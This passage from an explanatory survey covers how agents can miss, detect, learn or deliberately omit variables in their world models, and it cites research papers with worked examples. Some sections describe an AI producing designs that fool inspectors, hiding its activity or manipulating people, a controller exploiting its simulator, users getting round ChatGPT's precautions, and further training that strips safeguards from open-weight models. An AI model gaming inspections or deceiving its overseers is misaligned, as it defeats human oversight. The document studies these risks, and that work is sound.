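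Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state for each hour consisted of average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected states made from one, two or three hours of data, but not four. Of ten policies learned using states made from one to ten hours of data, the four-hour policy had the highest estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for the one-hour policy. These estimates come from the same six people's records, not from treating anyone with the policies.

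If the test keeps rejecting no matter how much history the state includes, the procedure reports a hidden variable. The researchers checked this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and an agent listens for it, hearing it on the correct side 70% of the time. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the test detected the missing variable more than half the time in almost every setting. When they added the tiger's true location to the state, the test rejected only about 10% of the time.

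A rejection doesn't identify the missing variable. The diabetes result might reflect food and insulin that the body was still absorbing, but the test can't confirm that. Passing the test doesn't prove that the state is complete either, because if the owners decide about the rug at random before each run, their choices form no detectable pattern.

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score for how much history matters. A flexible model first predicts the next observation from the present one and the action. Two simpler models then try to predict its errors, one using only the present step and the other also using the two steps before it. If their average squared errors are $E_{\text{now}}$ and $E_{\text{history}}$, the score is

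$$\frac{E_{\text{now}} - E_{\text{history}}}{E_{\text{now}}}$$

with negative results counted as zero. An earlier version, in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used a test that assumed linear relationships.

Mysore tried the new score on a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Hiding the velocities of the cart and pole raised the score from 0.00 to 0.42. With the velocities hidden, an agent that used only the current observation earned a reward of 43, while one that also used the two previous observations earned 500, the same as with the velocities visible. But when an untrained agent moved the cart at random, hiding the velocities raised the score only to 0.002. Mysore suggests that a trained agent spends more time in situations where velocity matters. Data collected early in training may therefore give little sign of a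 variable that the agent will need later.

The score was much less reliable in a broader test, in which Mysore added noise that persisted from one step to the next. A good score should rise as the noise becomes more persistent, but this one rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning method and fell in 8. In the cases where it fell, the flexible model had learned the pattern of the noise, so the history could not help predict its remaining errors. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is complete, especially in tasks with few variables, where most of these failures occurred.

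### Watching for failed predictions

An agent with a learned world model can also compare its predictions with what happens. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) describes a system that predicts the next 16 steps and measures the average difference between predicted and actual observations. If the difference passes a threshold, the system can trigger an emergency stop.

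In one simulation, Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% while a figure was walking, and the world model's prediction error rose each time the figure fell. In another, they made a robot arm's elbow turn three times as far as before in response to the same command. The average error more than doubled, and the largest errors were in the elbow's speed, which indicated where the fault was. They also hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, which produced a clear peak in the error. Some other changes were too small to distinguish from noise in the average error, but they were often visible in the errors for individual variables. Domberg and Schildbach stress that their method detects abnormal situations but cannot interpret them.

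Designers must decide how much error should trigger an alarm. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses a model made of explicit rules and raises an alarm when the same rule fails twice in a row. Suppose the box-pushing robot had a rule that pushing never causes damage, and a rug were in the way on a random 10% of runs. The robot would make 110 pushes on average before the alarm, dirtying the rug about 11 times. An alarm after a single failure would come sooner, but every faulty sensor reading would also trigger it.

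Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, argue that choosing a threshold requires some idea of what will go wrong. They want to detect novelties, which they define as lasting changes that nobody anticipated during training. Their method instead compares several versions of the world model's internal description of the current picture. Let $p_{hx}$ be the description based on both the agent's history and the picture, $p_h$ the one based on history alone, $p_x$ the one based on the picture alone, and $p_0$ the one based on neither. With $D$ again standing for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the method reports a novelty if

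$$D(p_{hx} \,\|\, p_h) \;>\; D(p_{hx} \,\|\, p_0) - D(p_{hx} \,\|\, p_x)$$

The left side measures how badly the model predicted the picture from the history. The right side measures how much the picture would help a model that had no history. In normal conditions, a well-trained model predicts accurately, so the left side is smaller. The researchers tested the method on changes such as lava appearing in a grid world and cars becoming invisible in the video game *Freeway*.

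Novelty detection can also guide planning. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) uses it to keep plans within situations similar to those in the world model's training data. This might have stopped the *Doom* controller from exploiting gaps in its learned simulator.

All these methods work best when the omitted variable had no effect during training and then begins to matter. A robot trained only on bare floors expects no damage, so its first dirty rug is a surprise. A robot trained with a rug in the way on a random 10% of runs already expects damage at that rate. Its average error is

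$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

and further training will not reduce it.

This is also a problem for methods that use errors to decide what to explore. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards an agent for going where its predictions can still improve. It subtracts the error that would remain after training from the present error, so that the agent doesn't waste time on random events. In practice, according to the paper, this remainder also includes errors that the particular model cannot reduce. For the box-pushing robot, the remainder is the whole error of 0.18, so the robot would get no reward for investigating the damage.

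### Omissions that leave no trace

If the robot has no damage sensor and boxes slide equally well over rugs and boards, its records of positions, $D$, have the same probability whether or not the room has a rug:

$$P(D \mid \text{rug}) = P(D \mid \text{no rug})$$

Any test that uses only these records will raise an alarm equally often in rooms with and without rugs. A more sensitive test would produce more false alarms in rooms without rugs, and more data would not help. A variable that leaves no trace in the features or outcomes an agent records cannot be found from those records, no matter how much harm it does.

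An expert can get around this limit because each label is a new outcome that depends on the floor. The expert doesn't need to have thought of rugs beforehand, since most people recognize a stain as a problem when they see one. But the robot can still attach those labels only to the descriptions it has. If the rug is equally likely to be on any square and nothing else in the model is related to it, the classifier has no basis for marking some pushes as riskier than others. The robot must then ask before every push or accept that it will sometimes dirty the rug. The labels also won't reveal damage that is too slow or too slight for the expert to notice, such as gradual wear on the floorboards.

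## How an agent can add variables it was not given

The expert's labels would be far more useful if the box-pushing robot had a floor variable to attach them to. Researchers have studied several ways for an agent to add variables to its model after the designer has finished it, either by searching for them alone or with help from people.

### Finding new actions by trial and error

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that knows there may be actions it is unaware of, like someone who starts a video game without reading the instructions. The paper's model adds an action called "explore" to an ordinary MDP. Exploring doesn't change the state, but it may reveal a new action, which the agent can then use.

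The discovery probability $D(j,t)$ is the chance that attempt number $t$ in a given state reveals a new action, if $j$ actions remain to be found there and all earlier attempts have failed. It rises with $t$ when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because less of the surface is left to check. It stays constant if each attempt is a random test. It may fall when a mathematician looks for a proof, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists.

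If one action remains, the chance that $t$ attempts all fail is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 - D(1,i)\big)$$

The agent's aim is to get within a chosen margin of the best possible average reward, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. Whether it can do so depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities:

- **Never.** If $\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t)$ is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. This assumes that a missing action could earn more than the best policy using known actions. If the agent knows of only one state, the condition applies to $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of missing actions.
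- **Slowly.** If the sum is infinite, an algorithm exists, but it may need exponential time. This happens if the sum of the first $T$ terms grows only as fast as $\ln(\ln T + 1)$, apart from constants, and each $D(1,t)$ stays below some fixed number less than 1.
- **In polynomial time.** If the sum of the first $T$ terms is at least $m_1 \ln T + m_2$, for constants $m_1 > 0$ and $m_2$, the time needed grows only as a power of quantities such as the number of states and $1/\delta$.

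The first row of this table is an example from the paper. The second shows slow learning, and the last two show learning in polynomial time.

| Chance that attempt $t$ succeeds | Chance that $t$ attempts all fail | Attempts for a 90% chance of success | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | $(t+2)/(2(t+1))$ | Impossible | Impossible |
| $1 - \ln(t+1)/\ln(t+2)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(t+2)$ | 1,022 | About $10^{30}$ |
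| $1/(t+1)$ | $1/(t+1)$ | 9 | 99 |
| 1% | $0.99^t$ | 230 | 459 |

In the first row, the chance of failure stays above one half no matter how long the agent explores. This is true even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would earn. Similarly, a mathematician can know that a proof would be very valuable and still not find it.

The last row resembles Halpern and colleagues' example of learning to fly a helicopter. If the agent picks at random from a finite set of control settings, its chance of finding a useful one is the same on each try.

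Their algorithm treats anything the agent has not yet tried often enough as if it earned the highest possible reward, so the agent has a reason to try it. The agent stops exploring a state after $K_0$ attempts, the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K_0} D(1,t) \ge \ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is an upper bound on the number of states. For the robot with 600 states, a 1% chance per attempt and $\delta$ at 5%, $K_0$ is 1,078. That could mean 646,800 attempts over the whole room, so even polynomial time can be too long in practice.

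The theorems also assume that discovery is never harder when more actions are missing. In an example where this assumption is false, the discovery probability $D(j,t)$ is $1/(t+j)$, so $t$ attempts all fail with probability $j/(t+j)$. After 1,000 failures, the agent cannot rule out that 9,000 actions remain, because it would then have had a 90% chance of finding none. If the agent had an upper bound on the number of actions, it could work out when to stop exploring.

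The model takes $D$ as given and doesn't specify what exploring consists of. A designer who doesn't know what the agent is missing will often have little idea how likely the agent is to find it.

### Why a new state is easier to notice than a new variable

Halpern and colleagues write that being unaware of some states causes no major problems. This seems to conflict with the work of Innes and Lascarides, whose agent may need an expert's help to discover a variable.

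The two papers are about different kinds of ignorance. In the first, the agent can tell when it has reached a new state. If the box-pushing robot entered a hallway it had never visited, its position would not match any on record, so it could add that position as a new state and start learning about it.

When the robot reaches the rug, it describes the situation as it has many times before, so it has no new state to add. The algorithm of Halpern and colleagues counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and treats the result as known once the count is high enough. After enough runs, it would therefore treat pushing as fully understood, even though the count mixed pushes on boards with pushes on the rug.

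### Learning variables from corrections

The agent in Innes and Lascarides starts with some of the true variables and actions, and an expert tells it about others only when necessary. The process works like this:

1. The agent learns from its own experience, acting at random on 10% of steps.
2. The expert speaks up if three conditions hold: enough steps have passed since the last advice, the agent is losing too much reward or taking too long to finish, and a better action was available. In the standard version, "enough steps" means more than 10.
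3. The expert says only that a certain action would have been better in the last step. If the agent did not know about that action, it does now.
4. The agent records that the advice is correct in at least one real situation matching its description. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it also assumes that the advice applies whenever the description matches.
5. If two pieces of advice then contradict each other, the agent asks which variable had different values on the two occasions. The expert names one, and the agent adds it to its model.

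Suppose the robot takes a detour on bare boards and the expert says pushing would have been better. Later, with both positions the same, the robot pushes across the rug and the expert says a detour would have been better. The robot now has opposite instructions for two situations it describes identically. It asks what was different and learns about the floor covering.

Step 3 is deliberately ambiguous. A complete description could include dozens of variables the agent does not have, and a description limited to the variables it has could be false, because pushing is not always better at those two positions. "In the last step" is short and true, and the agent asks a useful question because it misunderstands the phrase.

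The agent can also learn from its rewards that it is missing a variable. If it gets two different rewards in what it describes as the same state, no reward function over its variables can fit both, so it asks the expert for another variable that affects the reward.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to or below the level the expert tolerates, provided that each variable changes the best action in at least one situation.

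They tested the method on two simulated tasks. The coffee-buying robot described earlier, which starts with one variable and one action, learned the best policy within 1,000 steps, in results averaged over 50 runs. In the larger task, an agent shapes, paints and joins parts in a factory. The full problem has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent began with four actions and one variable, whether the parts were connected, so at first it ignored product quality. It also converged on the best policy, in results averaged over 20 runs of 10,000 steps.

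In both tasks, an agent that restarted its learning after each discovery took longer. A very tolerant expert typically never told the coffee robot that it could pick up an umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough. This lowered the robot's reward only slightly. In the factory, the expert's tolerance had a larger effect on how fast the agent learned.

### If the expert is wrong

The guarantee depends on an expert who knows the true problem completely, is cooperative and never makes a mistake. Such an expert could in principle give the agent the whole model at the start. Innes and Lascarides reply that people often cannot list everything relevant in advance but can easily correct a particular mistake. That is a good reason to learn from corrections, but it also suggests that a real expert's knowledge will be incomplete.

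Suppose the owner is wrong 5% of the time and gives the robot 20 pieces of advice about one situation. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The robot would treat the resulting contradiction as a sign of a missing variable and ask the owner what was different. Some detail, such as the time of day, nearly always differs, so the owner could answer truthfully and the robot would add a useless variable. An agent whose expert can make mistakes needs to weigh the chance that a variable is missing against the chance that the expert was wrong. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

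The agent must also be able to observe the new variable. Being told about "floor covering" doesn't help a robot whose sensors measure only two positions.

### How to share out probability among new possibilities

When an agent adds a variable, it has to decide what to keep of its old beliefs. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 80% to damage being pure chance and 20% to damage depending on the robot's square. It then learns about the floor covering. The method of Innes and Lascarides reserves a share, 10% in their experiments, for hypotheses that include the new variable:

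| What damage depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 72% |
| The robot's square | 20% | 18% |
| The floor | Not considered | 8% |
| The robot's square and the floor | Not considered | 2% |

The first hypothesis is still four times as likely as the second. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a general theory of this kind of change. If $E$ and $F$ are events the agent already knew about, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are its probabilities before and after the discovery, then

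$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which evidence eliminates some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, including that an agent's ranking of gambles with known odds doesn't depend on which other options it is aware of.

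The robot also has to decide how much weight to give its old data. Its record of 10,000 pushes doesn't show which floor each was on. If it applied the full record to both floors, 20 damaging pushes in a row on a rug would barely change its estimate of 10%, as in the earlier example. Innes and Lascarides discard the counts and keep the old estimate as a weak starting guess. If that guess has the weight of five observations on each floor, the same 20 pushes raise the estimate for rugs to

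$$\frac{0.5 + 20}{5 + 20} = 82\%$$

and 20 clean pushes lower the estimate for boards to 2%.

Reverse Bayesianism fixes the ratios between old possibilities but not the share of probability that the new ones receive, so a designer chose the 10% above. A poor choice matters less if the agent gets evidence about the new variable before it has to act.

A more serious objection is that news of a possibility often brings other information with it. Suppose the owner finds a stain and thinks there is an 80% chance that the dog made it and a 20% chance that her son did. A neighbour then tells her that while he was out walking her dog, he saw a robot push a muddy box through the room. His remark adds the robot as a suspect, but it is also evidence that the dog is innocent, so the owner should no longer think the dog four times as likely as her son to have made the stain.

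*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles such cases by combining the expansion with ordinary updating. Reverse Bayesianism is then the special case in which the news rules out none of the old possibilities. The repair is convincing, although the agent still has to work out which part of the news is evidence.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers the argument that the rule can fail in strategic settings, because someone may reveal a possibility to influence the listener. For instance, a flooring company might tell the robot's owner that boxes can damage hidden cables. She should then consider both the new possibility and why the company mentioned it. The paper applies the rule only to possibilities that the listener cannot rule out after considering the other side's incentives.

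*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) points out that the 2013 theory also gives the agent no beliefs about whether it will discover anything new. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to agents who expect to learn of things they cannot yet imagine. Such an agent assigns a probability to discovering an unknown outcome. It also assigns a value to unknown outcomes, even though it cannot describe them and they may not exist.

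This could give the robot a reason to ask questions, which it lacked before. With the earlier payoffs, a variable for the floor is worth 3.6 per run to a robot that otherwise always takes the detour. If the robot assigned a 1% probability to lacking a variable worth that much, finding out would be worth about 0.036 per run. But the robot cannot estimate the 1% or the 3.6 from a model that omits the variable.

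### Teaching a robot a new feature by hand

Some features are easier to demonstrate than to name. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a person pushing a robot arm aside as it carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. If none of the features in the robot's reward function can explain the push, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The person does this with feature traces, movements that start where the feature is strongest and end where it is absent. For the laptop, she places the arm above it and moves outwards until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker along each path, while allowing for some mistakes. A path with 39 recorded positions therefore gives 741 comparisons between pairs of positions. A small neural network learns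 the feature $\phi$ from these comparisons, using the model

$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

The robot then adds $\phi$ to its reward function and uses the original push to work out how much it matters.

Usually, people instead demonstrate the whole task, and a network learns the entire reward from the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks with a real robot arm. The reward learned with feature traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the average demonstration contained 61 positions and the average trace only 39. From demonstrations, the network has to learn both what matters and how to trade it off. Demonstrations also contain little information about bad positions, because a good demonstrator avoids them.

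Twelve volunteers later taught features to a simulated arm. Their features were less accurate than an expert's but much better than untrained ones, and rewards built from them were better than rewards learned from expert demonstrations. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because all the volunteers had technical backgrounds and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away because its movement feels uncomfortable may not know how to demonstrate comfort. The follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets people teach several features one at a time before they demonstrate a task.

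The laptop's position was already among the 27 numbers that described the scene, but the reward function did not use it until feature traces added it. The box-pushing robot could learn about rugs this way only if it kept its camera images.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead describes a robot that learns rewards without any predefined features, so it is not restricted to a list that may be wrong. However, Bobu and colleagues explain that many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and the robot may pick one that fails in new situations.

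### Asking a language model for features

Researchers have also begun to use language models to suggest missing features, so that a person doesn't have to. For the box-pushing robot, a program could give the model a description of the task and the runs the owner corrected. The model might suggest the floor covering, the weight of the box and the time of day. The program would then measure each candidate on the recorded runs and keep those that help explain the corrections.

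With little feedback, irrelevant suggestions can easily look right. Suppose the owner has corrected three runs and accepted three. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is true half the time will separate the two groups perfectly with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

so about three out of 100 such suggestions would do so by luck. With ten runs of each kind, the probability falls to about one in 500,000. A longer list is more likely to include the right feature, but the robot then needs more feedback to identify it.

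The robot also needs a way to detect each variable the language model suggests. If it has stored its pictures, an image model could label the rugs in them and recover the past values that the agent in Innes and Lascarides has to do without. If it has no pictures, the suggestion mainly gives the owner a reason to buy a camera.

### Changing the room instead of the model

The owner may be able to solve the problem without changing the robot at all. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* gives the example of Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. In the paper's method, the robot plans its task and shows the user some sample routes. The user estimates the harm and chooses the change with the largest value of

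$$\text{reduction in harm} - \text{cost of the change}$$

The robot then plans again. If it can no longer do its task well enough, or the change hasn't reduced the harm, the user undoes the change and tries another.

Putting a protective sheet over the rug has the advantage over moving furniture that the robot's route stays the same, because its model contains neither rugs nor sheets. A sheet can also be better than giving the robot a new variable. With the earlier payoffs, a robot that sees the floor earns 9.6 on average because it sometimes has to take the detour. If a sheet prevents all the damage, the original robot can push every time and earn 10. The sheet is the better choice if using it reduces the payoff by less than 0.4 per run. It would also work if the rug covered the whole floor and left no detour.

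In simulations with 24 possible changes, the user needed to see at most five sample routes to choose a change that prevented the damage. The researchers also surveyed people about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while it cleans. Of 180 people who gave valid answers, about 74% were willing to put up a protective sheet, and about 64% of those would pay $10 for it. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what people would do at home.

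The method assumes that the side effects are not dangerous and that the user notices them. The robot also learns nothing, so it will dirty the next rug that the owner forgets to cover.

### What happens to the old goal

If the robot gets a new model, its goal may still refer to the old one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's account of what exists. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the goal would then have no clear meaning.

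His solution is to translate each new state into a mixture of old ones. If $\phi(s \mid s')$ is the share of new state $s'$ that corresponds to old state $s$, and $U$ is the old measure of value, the new measure is

$$U'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U(s)$$

A program looks for a translation in each direction between the two models, so that each can match, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about the effects of actions and the agent's observations.

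In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs of de Blanc's program gave the translation in the first two rows below. The last two rows show the resulting values for the agent's goal and for a different goal, standing on the third square of the old corridor.

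| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates as most people would expect, and the agent goes to the new right-hand end. An agent with the other goal would go to the new fourth square, one step from the right-hand end. But its designer might have chosen the old third square because it was two steps from the left-hand end, and would then want the agent on the new third square. We can't tell from the old model which the designer intended, because both descriptions applied to the same square.

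de Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, is too slow for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same.

A translated goal also leaves out whatever the old goal left out. When the box-pushing robot gets a variable for the floor, each old state splits into two, one with boards ahead and one with a rug ahead. The natural translation maps both back to the state they came from, so they have the same value and the robot still has no reason to go around the rug.

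The agent in Innes and Lascarides likewise first assumes that a newly discovered variable does not affect a state's value. It can correct this assumption because it keeps receiving rewards that depend on the true variables. A robot with only a translated goal receives no such rewards to correct it. It could instead treat the old goal as evidence of what its designer wanted, as in inverse reward design, and ask the owner whether she minds stains.

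## Leaving variables out on purpose

So far, the rug has been missing from the model by mistake, but designers also leave variables out deliberately. They may want a model that takes less compute to run, a model small enough to support a proof about the agent's behaviour, or a system that lacks knowledge they consider dangerous.

### The smallest simulation that will do

Developers can test an agent in a simulated world before releasing it, but a detailed simulation takes a lot of computing power. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how much of the world a simulation can omit without the agent being able to tell. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer sends a brain in a vat such convincing signals that the brain cannot tell it has no body.

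Their answer depends on the agent's interface, their term for the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. No agent can distinguish two simulations with the same interface, so a tester can choose the more convenient one.

In an example from Rosas and colleagues, a robot handles a deck of cards with 13! possible orders, or about 6.2 billion. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. They suggest that, for one pass through the deck, the simulation need only track how many cards of each colour the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly $13^2$, or 169, states. After that, the cards repeat in the same order, so the simulation must also track the order of the colours, but fewer than 8,200 states are still enough.

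The usual way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave identically, but this doesn't always produce the smallest one. For example, a model might have four states, A, B, C and D, that all behave differently, where the probability of any sequence of outcomes starting from D equals the probability from A, plus that from B, minus that from C. No two states can merge, yet D is redundant, because the model can replace it with A, B and C at "probabilities" of 1, 1 and −1. Rosas and colleagues show that a designer who allows negative "probabilities" can always remove this kind of redundancy. They know of no general method for finding the smallest model with ordinary probabilities.

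A model with negative numbers still gives the correct probability of everything the agent observes. But nothing can be in a state with a probability of −1, so a tester cannot run the model step by step and see what is happening in the simulated world. This is the trade-off the paper identifies between efficiency and interpretability. It recommends different models for different purposes:

- To save as much memory as possible, use a model that allows negative numbers.
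- To find out what an agent could learn, merge all histories that lead to the same predictions. The result is the smallest model that an agent could work out from its own experience as it goes along, and every other model of that kind reduces to it.
- To trace the cause of a bad outcome, use a model that can run backwards. This is possible only if the later state and the action between them give the probability of the earlier state, without help from other actions. Shuffling prevents this in the card example, but the robot's world becomes reversible if it can move the bottom card to the top instead of shuffling.

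These results guarantee that the simulation preserves what affects the agent, but it may leave out things the tester cares about. The original box-pushing robot receives only two positions. If boxes slide equally well on rugs and boards, the smallest simulation for this robot has no rug. The robot behaves in it exactly as it would in the living room, but the tester never sees a stain. The tester can avoid this only by thinking of stains beforehand and adding them to the outcomes the simulation has to reproduce.

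### Proofs that hold inside a model

Rosas and colleagues had in mind proposals such as the one by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. This paper describes a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
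- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, it can be an estimate of that limit that gets more accurate with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of release. A million miles of safe driving is good evidence about a self-driving car only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade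 once engineers had a better theory.

A verifier has to account for everything the world model allows, so leaving variables out makes a proof easier to find. It also reduces what the proof covers. Let $H$ be the set of real states that are harmful, and let $\phi(s)$ again be the model's description of the real state $s$. A specification can only refer to descriptions, so it amounts to a set $U$ of unacceptable ones. The probability of harm then satisfies

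$$P(s \in H) \;\le\; P(\phi(s) \in U) + P(s \in H \text{ and } \phi(s) \notin U)$$

The verifier bounds only the first term on the right, and that bound holds in reality only if the world model is accurate. For example, a verifier might prove that the box-pushing robot never leaves a box stuck in a corner. If the robot pushes a box over a rug on 10% of runs, the second term is 10% even though the proof is valid.

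The second term is certain to be zero only if every harmful state has an unacceptable description. When a harmful state and a harmless one share a description, the specification has to forbid both. Here it would have to forbid every push along the direct route, so the robot would take the detour even on bare boards.

Smith raised the same objection to proofs about the missile-warning system. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to a model. Their definition therefore requires the model to include every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A cautious model could assume that any square might have a rug, which would deal with a rug whose position is unknown. It would not help a designer who never thought of floor coverings, because the verifier cannot check whether the model includes every relevant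 effect. The proposal also allows several world models at once, which would help if at least one included the rug.

A specification may also need a formal definition of something like harm, which is hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues agree, and suggest using several specifications or learning a range of them.

Their best reply is that testing also depends on strong assumptions, such as that the test situations resemble those the system will meet later. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but testing is still worth doing because the two methods fail in different ways. Someone who watches the robot in a real living room for an hour may notice a stain that no proof about positions could cover.

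### Systems that do not model people

Some researchers would leave out certain variables even if they were easy to include. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for more work on advanced AI systems that have no model of what people want, what they approve of or how they think.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system with variables left out on purpose is easier to check. They imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. If it knows a lot about transport and nothing about people's judgement, a design that looks good to inspectors probably is good. If it can predict what inspectors will approve, it may have found a bad design that looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

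Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say half the system's designs are bad, and inspectors approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 90\%$$

If the system learns to make bad designs that pass inspection 95% of the time, the probability that a passing design is good falls to 50%, the same as with no inspection.

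Avoiding human models doesn't remove this problem completely. If engineers keep changing the system until its designs pass, they may select a version that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because the system itself isn't searching for designs that people will approve.

They also worry that a programming mistake could make a system pursue the wrong objective without limit. They would rather that objective concerned abstract puzzles than people, especially if the mistake reverses the objective's sign. A good model of human psychology would also make it easier for a faulty system to hide what it is doing or manipulate people. And if a system cares about what people value, someone could threaten those values to control it.

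Leaving out information about people has large drawbacks, which Kumar and Garrabrant discuss. This information is the most obvious guide to what would be useful, so without it somebody has to turn each task into a complete formal objective, and designers regularly leave things out of such objectives. Systems that model people may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant call their arguments indecisive, and their case is stronger for a system that proves theorems than for a household robot, which needs some way to tell which of its effects people would mind.

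Kumar and Garrabrant expect that a system trained in computer-generated environments is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Following their advice strictly would therefore mean giving up the way developers now train language models.

### Removing a subject from the training data

A less drastic option is to remove one dangerous subject from a language model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. It focused on open-weight models, whose developers publish the network's connection strengths. Anyone can train such a model further, which often undoes its safeguards.

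The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, a strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's online article about the experiment. The filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program to review the documents flagged in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents.

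The test questions covered harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind. Each had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. On the original set, a program could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

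| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, answers shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With all four answers shown together, they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so they had either kept some relevant knowledge or become good at eliminating wrong answers. Neither filter reduced the models' general knowledge much.

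The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of papers on the missing subject. The filtered models improved, but still did worse than the unfiltered model had before any extra training. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its processing fails when it encounters a chosen subject. That safeguard soon stopped working, even when the extra training used unrelated encyclopedia articles.

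The filter did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of scientific papers. A filtered model scored close to chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. The filter had removed facts but not the general ability to read and use them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using information in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a prompt that supplied the information.

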